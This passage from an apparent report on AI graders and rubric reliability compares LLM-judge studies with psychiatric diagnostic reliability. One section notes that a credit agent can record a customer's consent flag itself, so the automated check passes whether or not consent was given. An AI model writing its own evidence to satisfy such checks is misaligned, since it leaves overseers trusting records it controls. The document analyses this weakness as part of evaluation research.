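Researchers who study AI graders can grade the same saved answers with and without a checklist, a comparison the psychiatric trials lacked. Early work was encouraging. In 2024, CheckEval broke broad criteria such as fluency into yes-or-no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. TICK, from the same year, had a language model write a checklist for each task and reported closer agreement with human judgments.

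OpenBioRQ reports the largest recent gain in agreement between graders. Jeong first had AI graders score answers on a few abstract dimensions, using a continuous scale for each. The Spearman correlation between graders, which measures how similarly they rank the answers, was 0.35. It rose to 0.82 when the graders used a fixed checklist of five to eight items per question. A strong model had written each checklist before grading began, so every grader looked for the same things.

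This result supports the second premise for AI graders, but Jeong did not compare them with human experts. The new method also replaced a continuous scale with three possible verdicts (met, partly met and not met), so the list was not the only change. Part of the gain could come from averaging as well. Graders' mistakes on single items partly cancel out in a total, just as an exam with many questions is more dependable than one with a single question. If two graders' verdicts on one item have a correlation of r, their totals over k similar items have a correlation of

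kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

provided that their mistakes on different items are independent. With eight items and a correlation of only 0.4 on each, the totals correlate at 0.84. Graders can thus agree closely on totals without agreeing closely on what any one item means.

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' written answers, human graders similarly agreed less on single criteria than on the overall assessment, a sum of the scores.

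Comparisons with human judgments are less favorable to checklists. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI grading of 250 AI answers to written instructions. Three experts had rated each answer from one to five and answered yes-or-no questions about it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did the same two tasks. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the models agreed with the experts. Tau is 1 when two graders rank all the answers in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

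| Grading method | GPT-4o and experts | Llama 3.1 and experts |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Checklist, each item in a separate request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Checklist, all items in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

For both models, the overall rating agreed best with the experts. The checklist did far worse when the model received all the items at once, because it then answered "yes" to nearly everything. The items were worded identically in the last two rows, so this drop comes entirely from how the graders applied the list. The smaller gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret because a five-point rating and a share of "yes" answers are different scales.

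The experts' checklist scores and overall ratings also matched only moderately (tau = 0.534), about as closely as GPT-4o's overall ratings matched the experts'. The checklist and the overall rating therefore seem to capture partly different things, so agreement on one cannot substitute for agreement on the other.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight AI graders with six kinds of checklist. Each grader judged every case ten times without a checklist, and the researchers then supplied one only if the ten verdicts were inconsistent. When graders chose the better of two answers, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of grader and checklist. Using no checklist gave the worst results for six of the eight graders. When graders scored a single answer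 from one to five, selective use made no significant difference in any combination.

One plausible explanation is that the human judgments were more consistent for pairs than for single answers. Annotators had agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, so a checklist had a clear standard to capture. For single answers, the experts' scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones, and no checklist can bring a grader into close agreement with experts who disagree among themselves. Huynh and colleagues used the same 250 single answers, so the two disappointing results are not independent.

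### Agreement on individual items

Kappas for single items vary widely, even within one rubric. The figures below come from graders who had the same written items. The HealthBench figure is the rough estimate from the physicians' verdicts.

| Items | Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from official exam answers | Two people | 0.82 |
| Facts from official exam answers | AI grader and each person | 0.64, 0.69 |
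| Fidelity to an assigned persona | AI grader and each of three people | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Expert depth of content | AI grader and each of three people | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Suitable register and genre | AI grader and each of three people | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Consistent style across a conversation | AI grader and each of three people | 0.06 to 0.51 |
| Coverage of findings in AI research | Two AI graders | 0.53 |
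| HealthBench consensus items | Physicians | about 0.36 |

The exam items come from *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams. A model split each official answer into separate points. For a question about the role of the molecule ATP in muscle contraction, one item requires the answer to name the proteins actin and myosin. A grader can check such an item by looking for two words, and the two human graders gave the same verdict 94.5% of the time.

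The items on persona, depth, register and style come from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots answer when users assign them a role such as "cardiologist". A model wrote a few yes-or-no questions for each quality, and three people independently graded 100 pairs of answers. They agreed with the AI grader much less on register and consistency of style than on expert depth, and they also agreed only weakly with one another on those style items.

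Items on persona fidelity, such as whether an answer sounds like a particular cardiologist, had the highest kappas in the study, even though they concern style. Ji and colleagues suggest that the assigned persona gave graders an explicit reference point. Graders have no comparable reference when they judge whether a tone is "appropriate". Whether an item gives graders something to compare the answer to may therefore predict agreement better than whether it concerns content or style.

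Other rubrics show the same tendency. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI graders agreed with people 78–84% of the time on which of two answers better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on which had the clearer execution. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two AI graders applied 931 items that AI researchers had written. The graders disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for items that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for items that called for listing things or for depth. The sorting was crude because it relied on keywords and could put one item in several groups.

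### Training, examples and easier cases

If a developer introduces a rubric, trains the graders and removes unclear cases at the same time, agreement among graders will probably rise, but the developer will not know how much of the rise came from the rubric. To find out, the developer could have comparable groups of graders score the same set of answers, with and without the rubric and with and without training.

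Studies that hold the list fixed show that the other changes matter. In the study of Hamilton depression ratings, experienced raters who had trained together agreed far better than those who had not. Rao and Callison-Burch tested calibration, which means showing a grader worked examples with the correct verdicts. Their AI grader applied 27 fixed items to students' chemistry answers and matched the human verdict 78.0% of the time. Adding five graded examples raised this to 80.7%, improving 54 verdicts but making 32 worse. A smaller model that other researchers had trained on such verdicts reached 86.8% with the same items, so training helped more here than the five examples did.

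Examples helped more with vaguer criteria. Huynh and colleagues also had GPT-4o score students' essays on qualities such as word choice. They kept the written description of word choice the same but added three graded essays and some context, and had GPT-4o score each quality in a separate request. Its agreement with human graders on word choice (tau) rose from 0.439 to 0.554. "Good word choice" is vague, and sample essays can show how the human graders applied it.

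Calibration can also contribute to a published kappa in ways that are easy to miss. Santos and colleagues revised their AI grader's instructions over several rounds, each time studying where it had disagreed with people. Its kappas of 0.64 and 0.69 reflect those revisions as well as the explicit items.

Case selection can have a similar effect. The DSM-IV field trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and Regier and colleagues expected lower reliability in their own trials partly for that reason. Huynh and colleagues found that the models' overall ratings of AI answers agreed significantly better with the experts' ratings when all three experts had given the same rating. A developer who tests a rubric only on such answers will report higher agreement than one who tests the same rubric on all the answers.

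## Judgment left inside each item

A rubric can specify which features count and how many an answer needs, but a grader still has to decide whether each feature is present. According to the third premise, this step takes little judgment, which is true of some items. Two graders can easily tell whether an answer about a missed warfarin tablet names any signs of bleeding, because one of them can point to the sentence. But if the item asks whether the answer explains those signs "adequately", they still have to judge how good the answer is, though only for that part of it.

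### Checkable items and judgment items

An item is checkable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts, whereas a judgment item requires interpretation, a decision about degree or a value judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, makes this distinction for AI agents that must follow regulations. A few lines of code can verify that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but code cannot verify that a disclosure is "adequate".

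A checkable item can be harder to grade than one that requires judgment. Counting the citations in a 90-page legal brief is slow, but two people who count carefully will get the same number. Most people would recognize a callous reply to a grieving widow in seconds, even though no fixed procedure defines callousness.

One sentence often combines a requirement that is easy to check with one that takes judgment. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline means comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. Psychiatric criteria also mix the two. The criteria for schizophrenia set a minimum duration, but they also require the patient's functioning to be "markedly" below its earlier level for a "significant portion of time". *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific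 Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation*, an article on insanity evaluations, objects that nobody can tell what a significant portion of time is.

| Where the item comes from | What a fixed procedure can settle | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Financial regulation | The firm disclosed the conflict within three business days | The conflict was "material" |
| Criteria for schizophrenia | The illness has lasted at least six months | Functioning is "markedly" below its earlier level |
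| Rubric for the chest-pain answer | The reply mentions calling an ambulance | The reply conveys "appropriate" urgency |

Clinicians who have the same dates should reach the same verdict on the middle column, though they can still disagree if a patient gives them different dates. Splitting a mixed sentence into two items shows where the remaining disagreement is but doesn't reduce it. Graders will agree about the deadline and still argue about materiality.

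Judgment words can be ambiguous or vague, a distinction Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) draw in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall, even though everyone knows what the word means. A rubric writer can remove an ambiguity by naming the intended sense. Vagueness is harder to remove because removing it requires a cutoff, and any cutoff will separate some nearly identical cases. "Appropriate urgency" is both ambiguous and vague. It could refer to the reply's tone or to how soon it tells the man to get help, and a grader who has chosen one meaning must still decide how much urgency is enough.

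### "Clinically significant" distress

The most common psychiatric criterion that calls for judgment requires symptoms to cause "clinically significant" distress or impairment. Earlier editions of the DSM mostly left this idea in an introduction that clinicians rarely read. DSM-IV wrote it into the criteria for nearly half of its categories, according to *Setting Boundaries for Psychiatric Disorders*. *A close look at sociality in DSM criteria* (Zagaria and Zennaro, 2023) found it, sometimes in modified wording, in 85% of the 192 DSM-5 categories examined.

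The requirement addresses a real problem. According to an article in Psychiatric Times, severe cases are clearly illness, but mild cases of most disorders shade into normal life. The article calls "clinically significant" a necessarily vague term. Suppose a teacher dreads meetings with parents and loses a night's sleep before each one, but attends them all. Two clinicians could agree about every symptom of social anxiety and still disagree about whether the lost sleep is significant enough for a diagnosis.

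A vague item does not always affect the outcome. Spitzer and Jerome Wakefield, a critic of how the manual separates disorder from normal distress, examined the clinical significance requirement in *DSM-IV Diagnostic Criterion for Clinical Significance*. They judged it redundant for many diagnoses, because anyone with the listed symptoms would already be significantly impaired. For some others, they thought it might help exclude people who were distressed but not ill.

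A developer can check a rubric for the same redundancy by reversing the verdicts on a vague item and counting how many answers change between passing and failing overall. If few change, graders' disagreement about that item matters little.

### Two readings of the criteria for endogenous depression

Vague items can also lead research centers to contradictory findings. Zimmerman, Coryell and Black (1990) proposed in *Variability in the application of contemporary diagnostic criteria* that this had happened in research on endogenous depression. Psychiatrists used this term for depression that seemed to arise from within the patient instead of in response to events. Both the Research Diagnostic Criteria and DSM-III, which called it melancholia, listed its symptoms.

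The contradictory findings concerned the dexamethasone suppression test, which researchers hoped would identify endogenous depression. A patient takes dexamethasone, a synthetic hormone that normally makes the body produce less cortisol, and the test is positive if cortisol stays high. In *Diagnosis of endogenous depression*, a study of 89 depressed outpatients, the test was positive for 40% of those whom clinicians had diagnosed with endogenous depression and about 2% of the other patients (a specificity of 98%).

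Later studies conflicted. Zimmerman's team noted that researchers who interpreted the Research Diagnostic Criteria narrowly had found a highly significant association between endogenous depression and a positive test, while those who interpreted them broadly had not. To see how this could happen, suppose ten of 60 depressed patients test positive.

| How the center reads the criteria | Positive tests among patients with endogenous depression | Positive tests among other depressed patients |
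|---|---|---|
| Narrowly | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Broadly | 9 of 40 (23%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

The patients and blood results are the same in both rows. The broad reading adds 20 patients, only one of whom tested positive, to the endogenous group. The difference is statistically significant in the first row but not in the second (Fisher's exact test), so one center would report confirming the association and the other would report failing to replicate it.

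Zimmerman's team diagnosed 60 depressed patients under two interpretations of each set of criteria to test whether the choice of interpretation could affect diagnoses in practice. The rates of both diagnoses and individual symptoms differed significantly, so some of the disagreement arose within the items. The team hypothesized that differing interpretations had caused the conflict over the blood test, but this comparison does not prove it.

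Small differences in how raters judge each item can become large differences in diagnosis. The Research Diagnostic Criteria required six of 11 symptoms for a definite diagnosis of endogenous depression. One rater might interpret the items narrowly and find each symptom in 40% of depressed patients, while another interprets them broadly and finds each in 50%. If the symptoms occurred independently, the first rater would diagnose 25% of the patients and the second 50%. Real symptoms tend to occur together, which would make the gap smaller.

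Raters at one center may agree closely with one another but read the criteria differently from raters at other centers. *A Method to Detect Intercenter Differences* (1993) proposed comparing each center's interview diagnoses with diagnoses based on patients' own answers to a questionnaire. Zimmerman and colleagues used both methods with 60 inpatients with major depression and divided the number of interview diagnoses by the number of questionnaire diagnoses. The ratio was higher when they applied the criteria broadly. Patients' answers are also biased, but those biases are less likely to differ systematically between centers.

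AI developers can do this more easily because they can copy an answer exactly. If two grading teams mark the same 200 answers, comparing their pass rates on each item will show which team reads it more broadly. High agreement within each team would not reveal this difference.

### Why HealthBench physicians disagree

HealthBench's physicians might likewise divide into broad and narrow readers. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this with the 60,896 physician verdicts on its 34 consensus items. They treated each verdict as the sum of four parts:

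verdict = overall average + physician effect + item effect + remainder

The physician effect is positive for a lenient physician and negative for a strict one. The item effect is positive for an item that most answers meet. The researchers estimated how much each part contributed to the variance in verdicts.

| Part | Share of variance in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Physician identity | 2.4% |
| Item identity | 15.8% |
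| Remainder | 81.8% |

Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the overall disagreement rate of 22.5% by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in strictness accounted for more of the variance in the studies of work disability (7% to 24%), but those psychiatrists were answering a broader question than whether a reply meets one item.

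A physician of average strictness can still read particular items unusually. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, it accounted for about half of the variance they had attributed to item identity. That suggests that stable personal readings of particular items explain roughly 8% of the total variance, more than three times the share for general strictness. These readings are the closest counterpart in HealthBench to the narrow and broad readings of endogenous depression.

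If nearly every answer meets one item and half of answers meet another, item identity will explain some of the variance even if the physicians always agree, so the 15.8% for item identity does not measure disagreement. In a separate analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas, item identity explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Disagreement was 19.2% for items on hedging, 25.8% for those on emergency referrals and 30.0% for those on seeking context. Rewriting a few bad items would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

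Three AI models classified the items' content as factual, procedural or normative (calling for an evaluation). Physicians disagreed more on items with more normative content, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The result is weak evidence that judgment words are harmless, because about 70% of the content was normative and there were few plainly factual items for comparison. The models' classifications also differed. One model labeled 71% of the content normative and another labeled 91%.

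Medical expertise did not remove the disagreement either. Physicians whose usual specialty matched the case disagreed about as often as others, although the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had graded. When Boberg and colleagues had doctors diagnose written psychiatric cases, agreement was only slightly higher among psychiatrists (0.50) than among residents (0.45), a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement depended more on the case. In one, 94% of the doctors chose bipolar disorder, while in another, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia.

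These disagreements among physicians limit how well an AI grader can score, because no grader can match verdicts that contradict one another. Researchers can score a grader with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader cannot score well by marking every item "met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

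### What the remaining 81.8% contains

The remainder that Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as noise in the physicians' judgment also includes real differences between answers, because their model has no term for the individual answer. If one reply tells a patient to call an ambulance and another does not, that difference counts toward the remainder even if two physicians agree perfectly about both replies.

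Because nearly every case had two graders, a rough calculation can separate these differences from disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. That rate was about 22%, so the variance within cases is about 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, which means that about 61% of it lay within cases and 39% between them. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% from the first figure and the items' 15.8% from the second divides the remainder into two parts:

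- About 59 percentage points are disagreement between physicians who graded the same answer.
- About 23 points are differences between answers that both physicians recognized, which is what a rubric should detect.

The 59 points have at least three possible sources. Physicians may have interpreted the item differently for that answer, and would do so again. A physician may have been undecided and might choose differently the next day. Or a physician may have overlooked a sentence. No physician graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell from the data whether an interpretation was stable or passing. When pathologists in one study looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite this study and suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder in HealthBench,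 though they have not measured it directly.

With only two graders per case, the pattern of disagreement is hard to interpret. When one physician passes an answer and the other fails it, there is no majority to show whether one of them made an unusual mistake or physicians in general are divided. Either cause alone could produce nearly the same disagreement rate as HealthBench's.

| | Scattered mistakes | Ambiguous cases |
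|---|---|---|
| What happens | Every case has a clear verdict, and each physician gets it wrong 13% of the time | Physicians are evenly divided on 45% of cases and always agree on the rest |
| Pairs of graders who disagree | 23% | 23% |
| Panels of five who split three to two | 13% | 28% |

More careful graders would fix the first benchmark, but the second needs clearer items, or its developers have to accept that graders will disagree. A developer could find out which kind of benchmark they have by having five physicians each grade the same few hundred cases. Having those physicians regrade some of the cases a month later would also show how often they contradict themselves.

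### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Information missing from a conversation had a clearer effect than most of the items' features. In a separate process, physicians had labeled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty is reducible when more information would help, as when a user omits a relevant fact or asks an ambiguous question, and irreducible when medicine has no settled answer.

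| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because two physicians who don't know which of two treatments works better can still agree that a good reply should say the evidence is unsettled. But if a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe and doesn't mention any kidney disease, one physician may picture a healthy adult and accept a simple yes, while another may fail any reply that doesn't ask about the kidneys. Both physicians have the same text but fill in the missing information differently, so this is not information variance in the usual sense.

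A second set of labels gave a similar result. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% where it had enough. Developers could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing facts to test conversations, but the gain may be modest because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The two groups of conversations may also have differed in other ways, including which consensus items applied.

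Adding facts would also change what the benchmark tests. Real users leave out relevant details, and a chatbot has to notice. In such cases, it may be better to leave the detail out and write an item that checks whether the chatbot asks for it, such as "Asks whether the user has kidney disease". Physicians might disagree about whether to include that item, but rarely about whether a reply meets it.

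### More detailed wording

Developers can also eliminate disagreement by having one AI grader score every answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model gives a single meaning to a word that has several legitimate ones. Courts and medical bodies also fix the meanings of words, but people can usually find out who made the decision and challenge it. An AI grader may apply one reading of "appropriate" to thousands of answers without anyone having chosen it. If developers wrote their preferred reading into the item, physicians could at least object to it.

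Psychiatrists have tried to improve a judgment item by rewriting it. DSM-III-R gave special weight to "bizarre" delusions, which it defined as beliefs that the patient's culture would regard as totally implausible. In *The reliability of three definitions of bizarre delusions*, Spitzer, First and colleagues had 12 raters judge 180 patients' delusions under this definition and two alternatives. Kappa was 0.64 for the original, 0.65 for one alternative and 0.45 for the other. All three definitions picked out largely the same delusions, and the new wording didn't help raters with borderline cases.

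DSM-5 kept the concept of a bizarre delusion but no longer used it to distinguish schizophrenia from delusional disorder, as *Structure of the Psychotic Disorders Classification in DSM-5* (2013) explains. It made a similar change for autism. Psychiatric News described a large study in which research sites weighed information differently and used different cutoffs when assigning patients specific autism diagnoses. The DSM-5 working group proposed combining these diagnoses into one. In both cases, clinicians could still disagree about the old distinction, but it had less effect on the diagnosis.

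HealthBench offers only indirect evidence on whether more detailed items reduce disagreement. Longer items did not produce significantly less disagreement, but a long item isn't necessarily precise.

Rhodes tested more directly whether detailed instructions help, though the task wasn't grading answers. He asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus to decide whether requirements were checkable or needed judgment. Each requirement was a single condition that a model had extracted from a longer rule.

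The models agreed almost perfectly on clear examples, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, their kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these requirements as checkable, while Llama classified 145 that way.

Rhodes then replaced the short definition of "checkable" with a much longer rubric containing a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of requirements on which the models' labels differed fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. A shorter rewrite that added no new guidance made little consistent difference to these shares, although some of the individual models' labels changed.

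With the longer rubric, the models agreed on 71 requirements they had previously disputed, but the answers they agreed on were often wrong. The table compares their accuracy with several alternatives.

| Requirements | How the label was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which the models agreed without the longer rubric | Unanimous label | 88.8% |
| The 71 newly agreed requirements | Majority label before the longer rubric | 49.3% |
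| The same 71 | Unanimous label under the longer rubric | 57.7% |
| The same 71 | Always answering "checkable" | 74.6% |
| Those newly agreed under a longer rubric with different examples | Unanimous label | 75.9% |

The gap between 88.8% and 57.7% exaggerates the rubric's failure, because the first group had already been easy for the models and the second hard. On the 71 hard requirements, the longer rubric raised accuracy from 49.3% to 57.7%, a gain of only six correct labels despite the large rise in agreement. In 29 of the 30 remaining errors, the models agreed that a checkable requirement needed judgment. The longer rubric seems to have made them more likely to label requirements as needing judgment, but not much better at telling which ones do.

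The worked examples also mattered more than a developer might expect. Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, left the rest of the rubric unchanged, and found 75.9% accuracy on the newly agreed requirements. Part of the difference may come from the requirements themselves, since the two versions produced agreement on overlapping but different sets. Still, a developer who tried only one set of examples could not tell how much the result depended on it.

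All these accuracy figures rely on reference labels assigned by another AI model. If that model labeled too many legal requirements checkable, the cautious consensus was more accurate than it appears. As a partial check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' labels. The four models again disagreed substantially (kappas of 0.34 to 0.48), but this time they all erred mainly by labeling rules as matters of judgment. The check supports the finding that models draw the boundary in different places, but it does not test whether the longer rubric's consensus was wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

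Graders of AI answers might benefit more from detailed wording than these models did, because deciding whether a reply meets an item is a different task. But a developer who lengthens a rubric and sees agreement rise should also check the new verdicts against careful expert judgments, especially for answers that graders used to disagree on.

### Rules that only look checkable

Rhodes cites a rule for a working credit agent, which must not set "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can check whether the value is true, but the agent itself writes that value. If a customer says "I suppose that's fine" and the agent records consent, the code will find that consent was logged. Someone has to read the conversation to decide whether the customer's words amounted to explicit consent, so the rule contains a judgment item.

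The four models often missed this kind of problem. They sorted 73 requirements from the credit agent's rules, of which 24 needed judgment. GPT-4o wrongly called 71% of those 24 checkable, compared with 1% of the judgment requirements in the regulatory texts. Claude Opus, the most cautious model on the agent's rules, made the same mistake on 29% of the 24. All four models agreed that 41 of the 73 requirements were checkable, but seven of those needed judgment. On these rules, the longer rubric left the share of disputed requirements unchanged at 33%.

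Agreement among the models is therefore a poor safeguard when they all overlook the same problem. Rhodes also considered accepting an automated check if it usually gave the same verdicts as an AI judge. On requirements from the AI Act, checks that closely matched the judge on one set of cases also matched it on new ones, but they were not consistently more likely to concern checkable requirements. A program can reproduce an AI model's verdicts even when reaching them takes judgment.

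Rhodes's own procedure tests the check itself. The check must rely on information that the agent cannot write, and its result must change when the relevant facts change but not when the record is reworded. The procedure rejects the consent rule because the agent controls the value. It accepted 20 of the 73 requirements, three of them wrongly. The unanimous models wrongly accepted seven, but the procedure left more than twice as many correctly checkable requirements to a judge as they did.

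Even this test can miss a judgment hidden in the data. One check used a field for whether the agent "gave restructuring advice", which a model filled in after reading the conversation. The field looked dependable because the model gave the same answer each time, but filling it in meant deciding what counts as restructuring advice, which was the difficult part.

The bank could keep the wording of the consent rule and change the evidence used to check it. If customers consent by pressing a button and the bank's system records the press, code can check that record without relying on the agent. Someone at the bank would still have to decide whether pressing a button counts as explicit consent, but only once, before any customer used the button.

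## Errors in applying a clear item

Dr. Novak made an observer error, a mistake in applying a clear item, when she skimmed the chest-pain reply and missed its last sentence. An item is ambiguous, by contrast, when its wording allows competent graders to reach different verdicts on the same answer. A developer can reduce ambiguity by rewriting the item, but that will not stop a grader from skimming.

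Researchers cannot tell from two conflicting verdicts alone which problem caused the conflict. They therefore change one thing at a time and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

| Test | What a careful grader does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same judgment | Gives the same verdict | A grader that makes the same mistake every time |
| Reword the item without changing its meaning | Gives the same verdict | A grader that ignores the item |
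| Reverse the item | Gives the opposite verdict | Mistakes on items that nobody reversed |
| Alter the answer so that it plainly meets or plainly fails the item | Passes one version and fails the other | Mistakes on less obvious answers |

The repeat test also provides a baseline for the other tests. If a grader changes 5% of its verdicts when the same input is repeated and 8% when the item is reworded, the rewording accounts for only three percentage points. When a verdict changes on a borderline answer, the grader may have switched between two reasonable readings, but if the answer is an obvious case, the grader has made a mistake.

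### Altered answers and reversed items

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader's verdict changes when the answer does. They took one item from each of 500 HealthBench conversations. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote one answer meant to meet the item and another meant to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, then graded both answers. It graded both correctly in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right, and passing every answer would get 0%.

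Qwen2.5-7B may have been right about some of the other 62.3% of pairs. Some answers that Mistral-7B wrote to violate an item may have met it by accident, and a careful grader would pass both answers in such a pair. Some items may also be ambiguous, as Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge. But these problems would have to affect most of the pairs to explain the result alone. If Mistral-7B had failed to violate the item in a fifth of the pairs, Qwen2.5-7B would still have reversed its verdict on at most 47% of the rest (37.7 out of 80).

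The result is a good reason not to use Qwen2.5-7B as a HealthBench grader. It provides little evidence about GPT-4.1, the grader in OpenAI's version, or about the much more capable models of 2026. Physicians could grade a sample of the same pairs to find out how many were sound.

The same team also reversed the items and left the answers unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another. These figures are harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both an item and its opposite. A reply that never mentions antibiotics fails both "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and "States that antibiotics treat viral infections". A careful grader should change every verdict only if the new item strictly negates the old one, as in "Does not state that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". That wording is so awkward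 that people might misread it too.

### Rewording a standard without changing it

Tests of newer models have found smaller errors. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked AI graders whether AI agents' recorded actions complied with a written safety policy. They reworded the policy by restructuring sentences, replacing phrases with synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not") or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions and three other features.

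A grader that ignored the policy would pass this test, so the researchers also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, which should change many verdicts from unsafe to safe.

| Grader | Verdicts that changed on repetition | Added by rewording | Verdicts that changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
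| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

All but one of the changes in the last column were from unsafe to safe, so the graders were clearly reading the policy. Of the three kinds of rewording, moving the exceptions changed verdicts most often for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, adding 9.1 points to DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of changed verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the table, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than when given the same wording again.

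Human annotators had labeled many of the agents' records under both a strict and a lenient standard, so the researchers could also separate clear cases, where both standards gave the same label, from ambiguous ones. On clear cases alone, rewording still added between 2.7 and 6.5 points for the four smaller models. This is good evidence of observer error, since people had confirmed that the rewording kept the policy's meaning and that the right verdict was not in dispute.

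Weng and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion than these figures support. They say graders respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but the table shows a large gap. They also rate GPT-5.6 Sol "fragile", largely because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after rewording that preserved the meaning. If verdicts changed at random, about 30% of the changes would fall into this group, because half the cases in the main sample were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning.

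An item's grammar can also cause grading errors. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote each of 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in four forms: a plain requirement, a negated sentence, a condition, and a rule with an exception. The first two forms meant the same thing, as did the last two. In tests in October 2026, six inexpensive models gave different verdicts on matching versions in 11–15% of cases. If the matching versions really were equivalent, at least one verdict in each mismatched pair was wrong, so at least 5.5–7.5% of all verdicts were wrong.

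Claude Haiku 4.5 applied one Korean item backwards. The item required that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The model correctly noted that the counselor summarized in the final turn, but then marked the item as violated. It gave the correct verdict on the plain Korean version and on both English versions.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim included for reference, changed its verdict between matching versions in at most 3.5% of the constructed test cases. It could have done better because it is more capable or because it used reasoning, which the researchers had turned off or minimized in the other models. Claude also drafted all the items, and no person checked that the matching versions were equivalent, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect real differences in meaning.

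### Reversed scales and noisy graders

Many rubrics use a numerical scale, which graders can also misread. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1, not 5, meant "excellent". They then converted the scores back and compared them with the original scores. Seven graders scored material from five benchmarks, and reversing the scale caused more disagreement than repeating the grading did in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark.

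Two of the graders show why the baseline matters. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the task but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 86.2% and 81.9%. A developer who looked only at repeatability would choose Gemma, whose scores depended more on which end of the scale was good. These results do not apply directly to yes-or-no items, which have no numbers to reverse.

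A larger comparison suggests that yes-or-no questions are less sensitive to wording than rating scales. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders the same cases under two versions of an instruction. Compared with repeating the same instruction, rewording it lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points when graders judged whether a statement was factually correct, and by 18 points when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. Ambiguity may explain part of the larger drop, because "coherence" is vague and new wording can move the line between a 3 and a 4.

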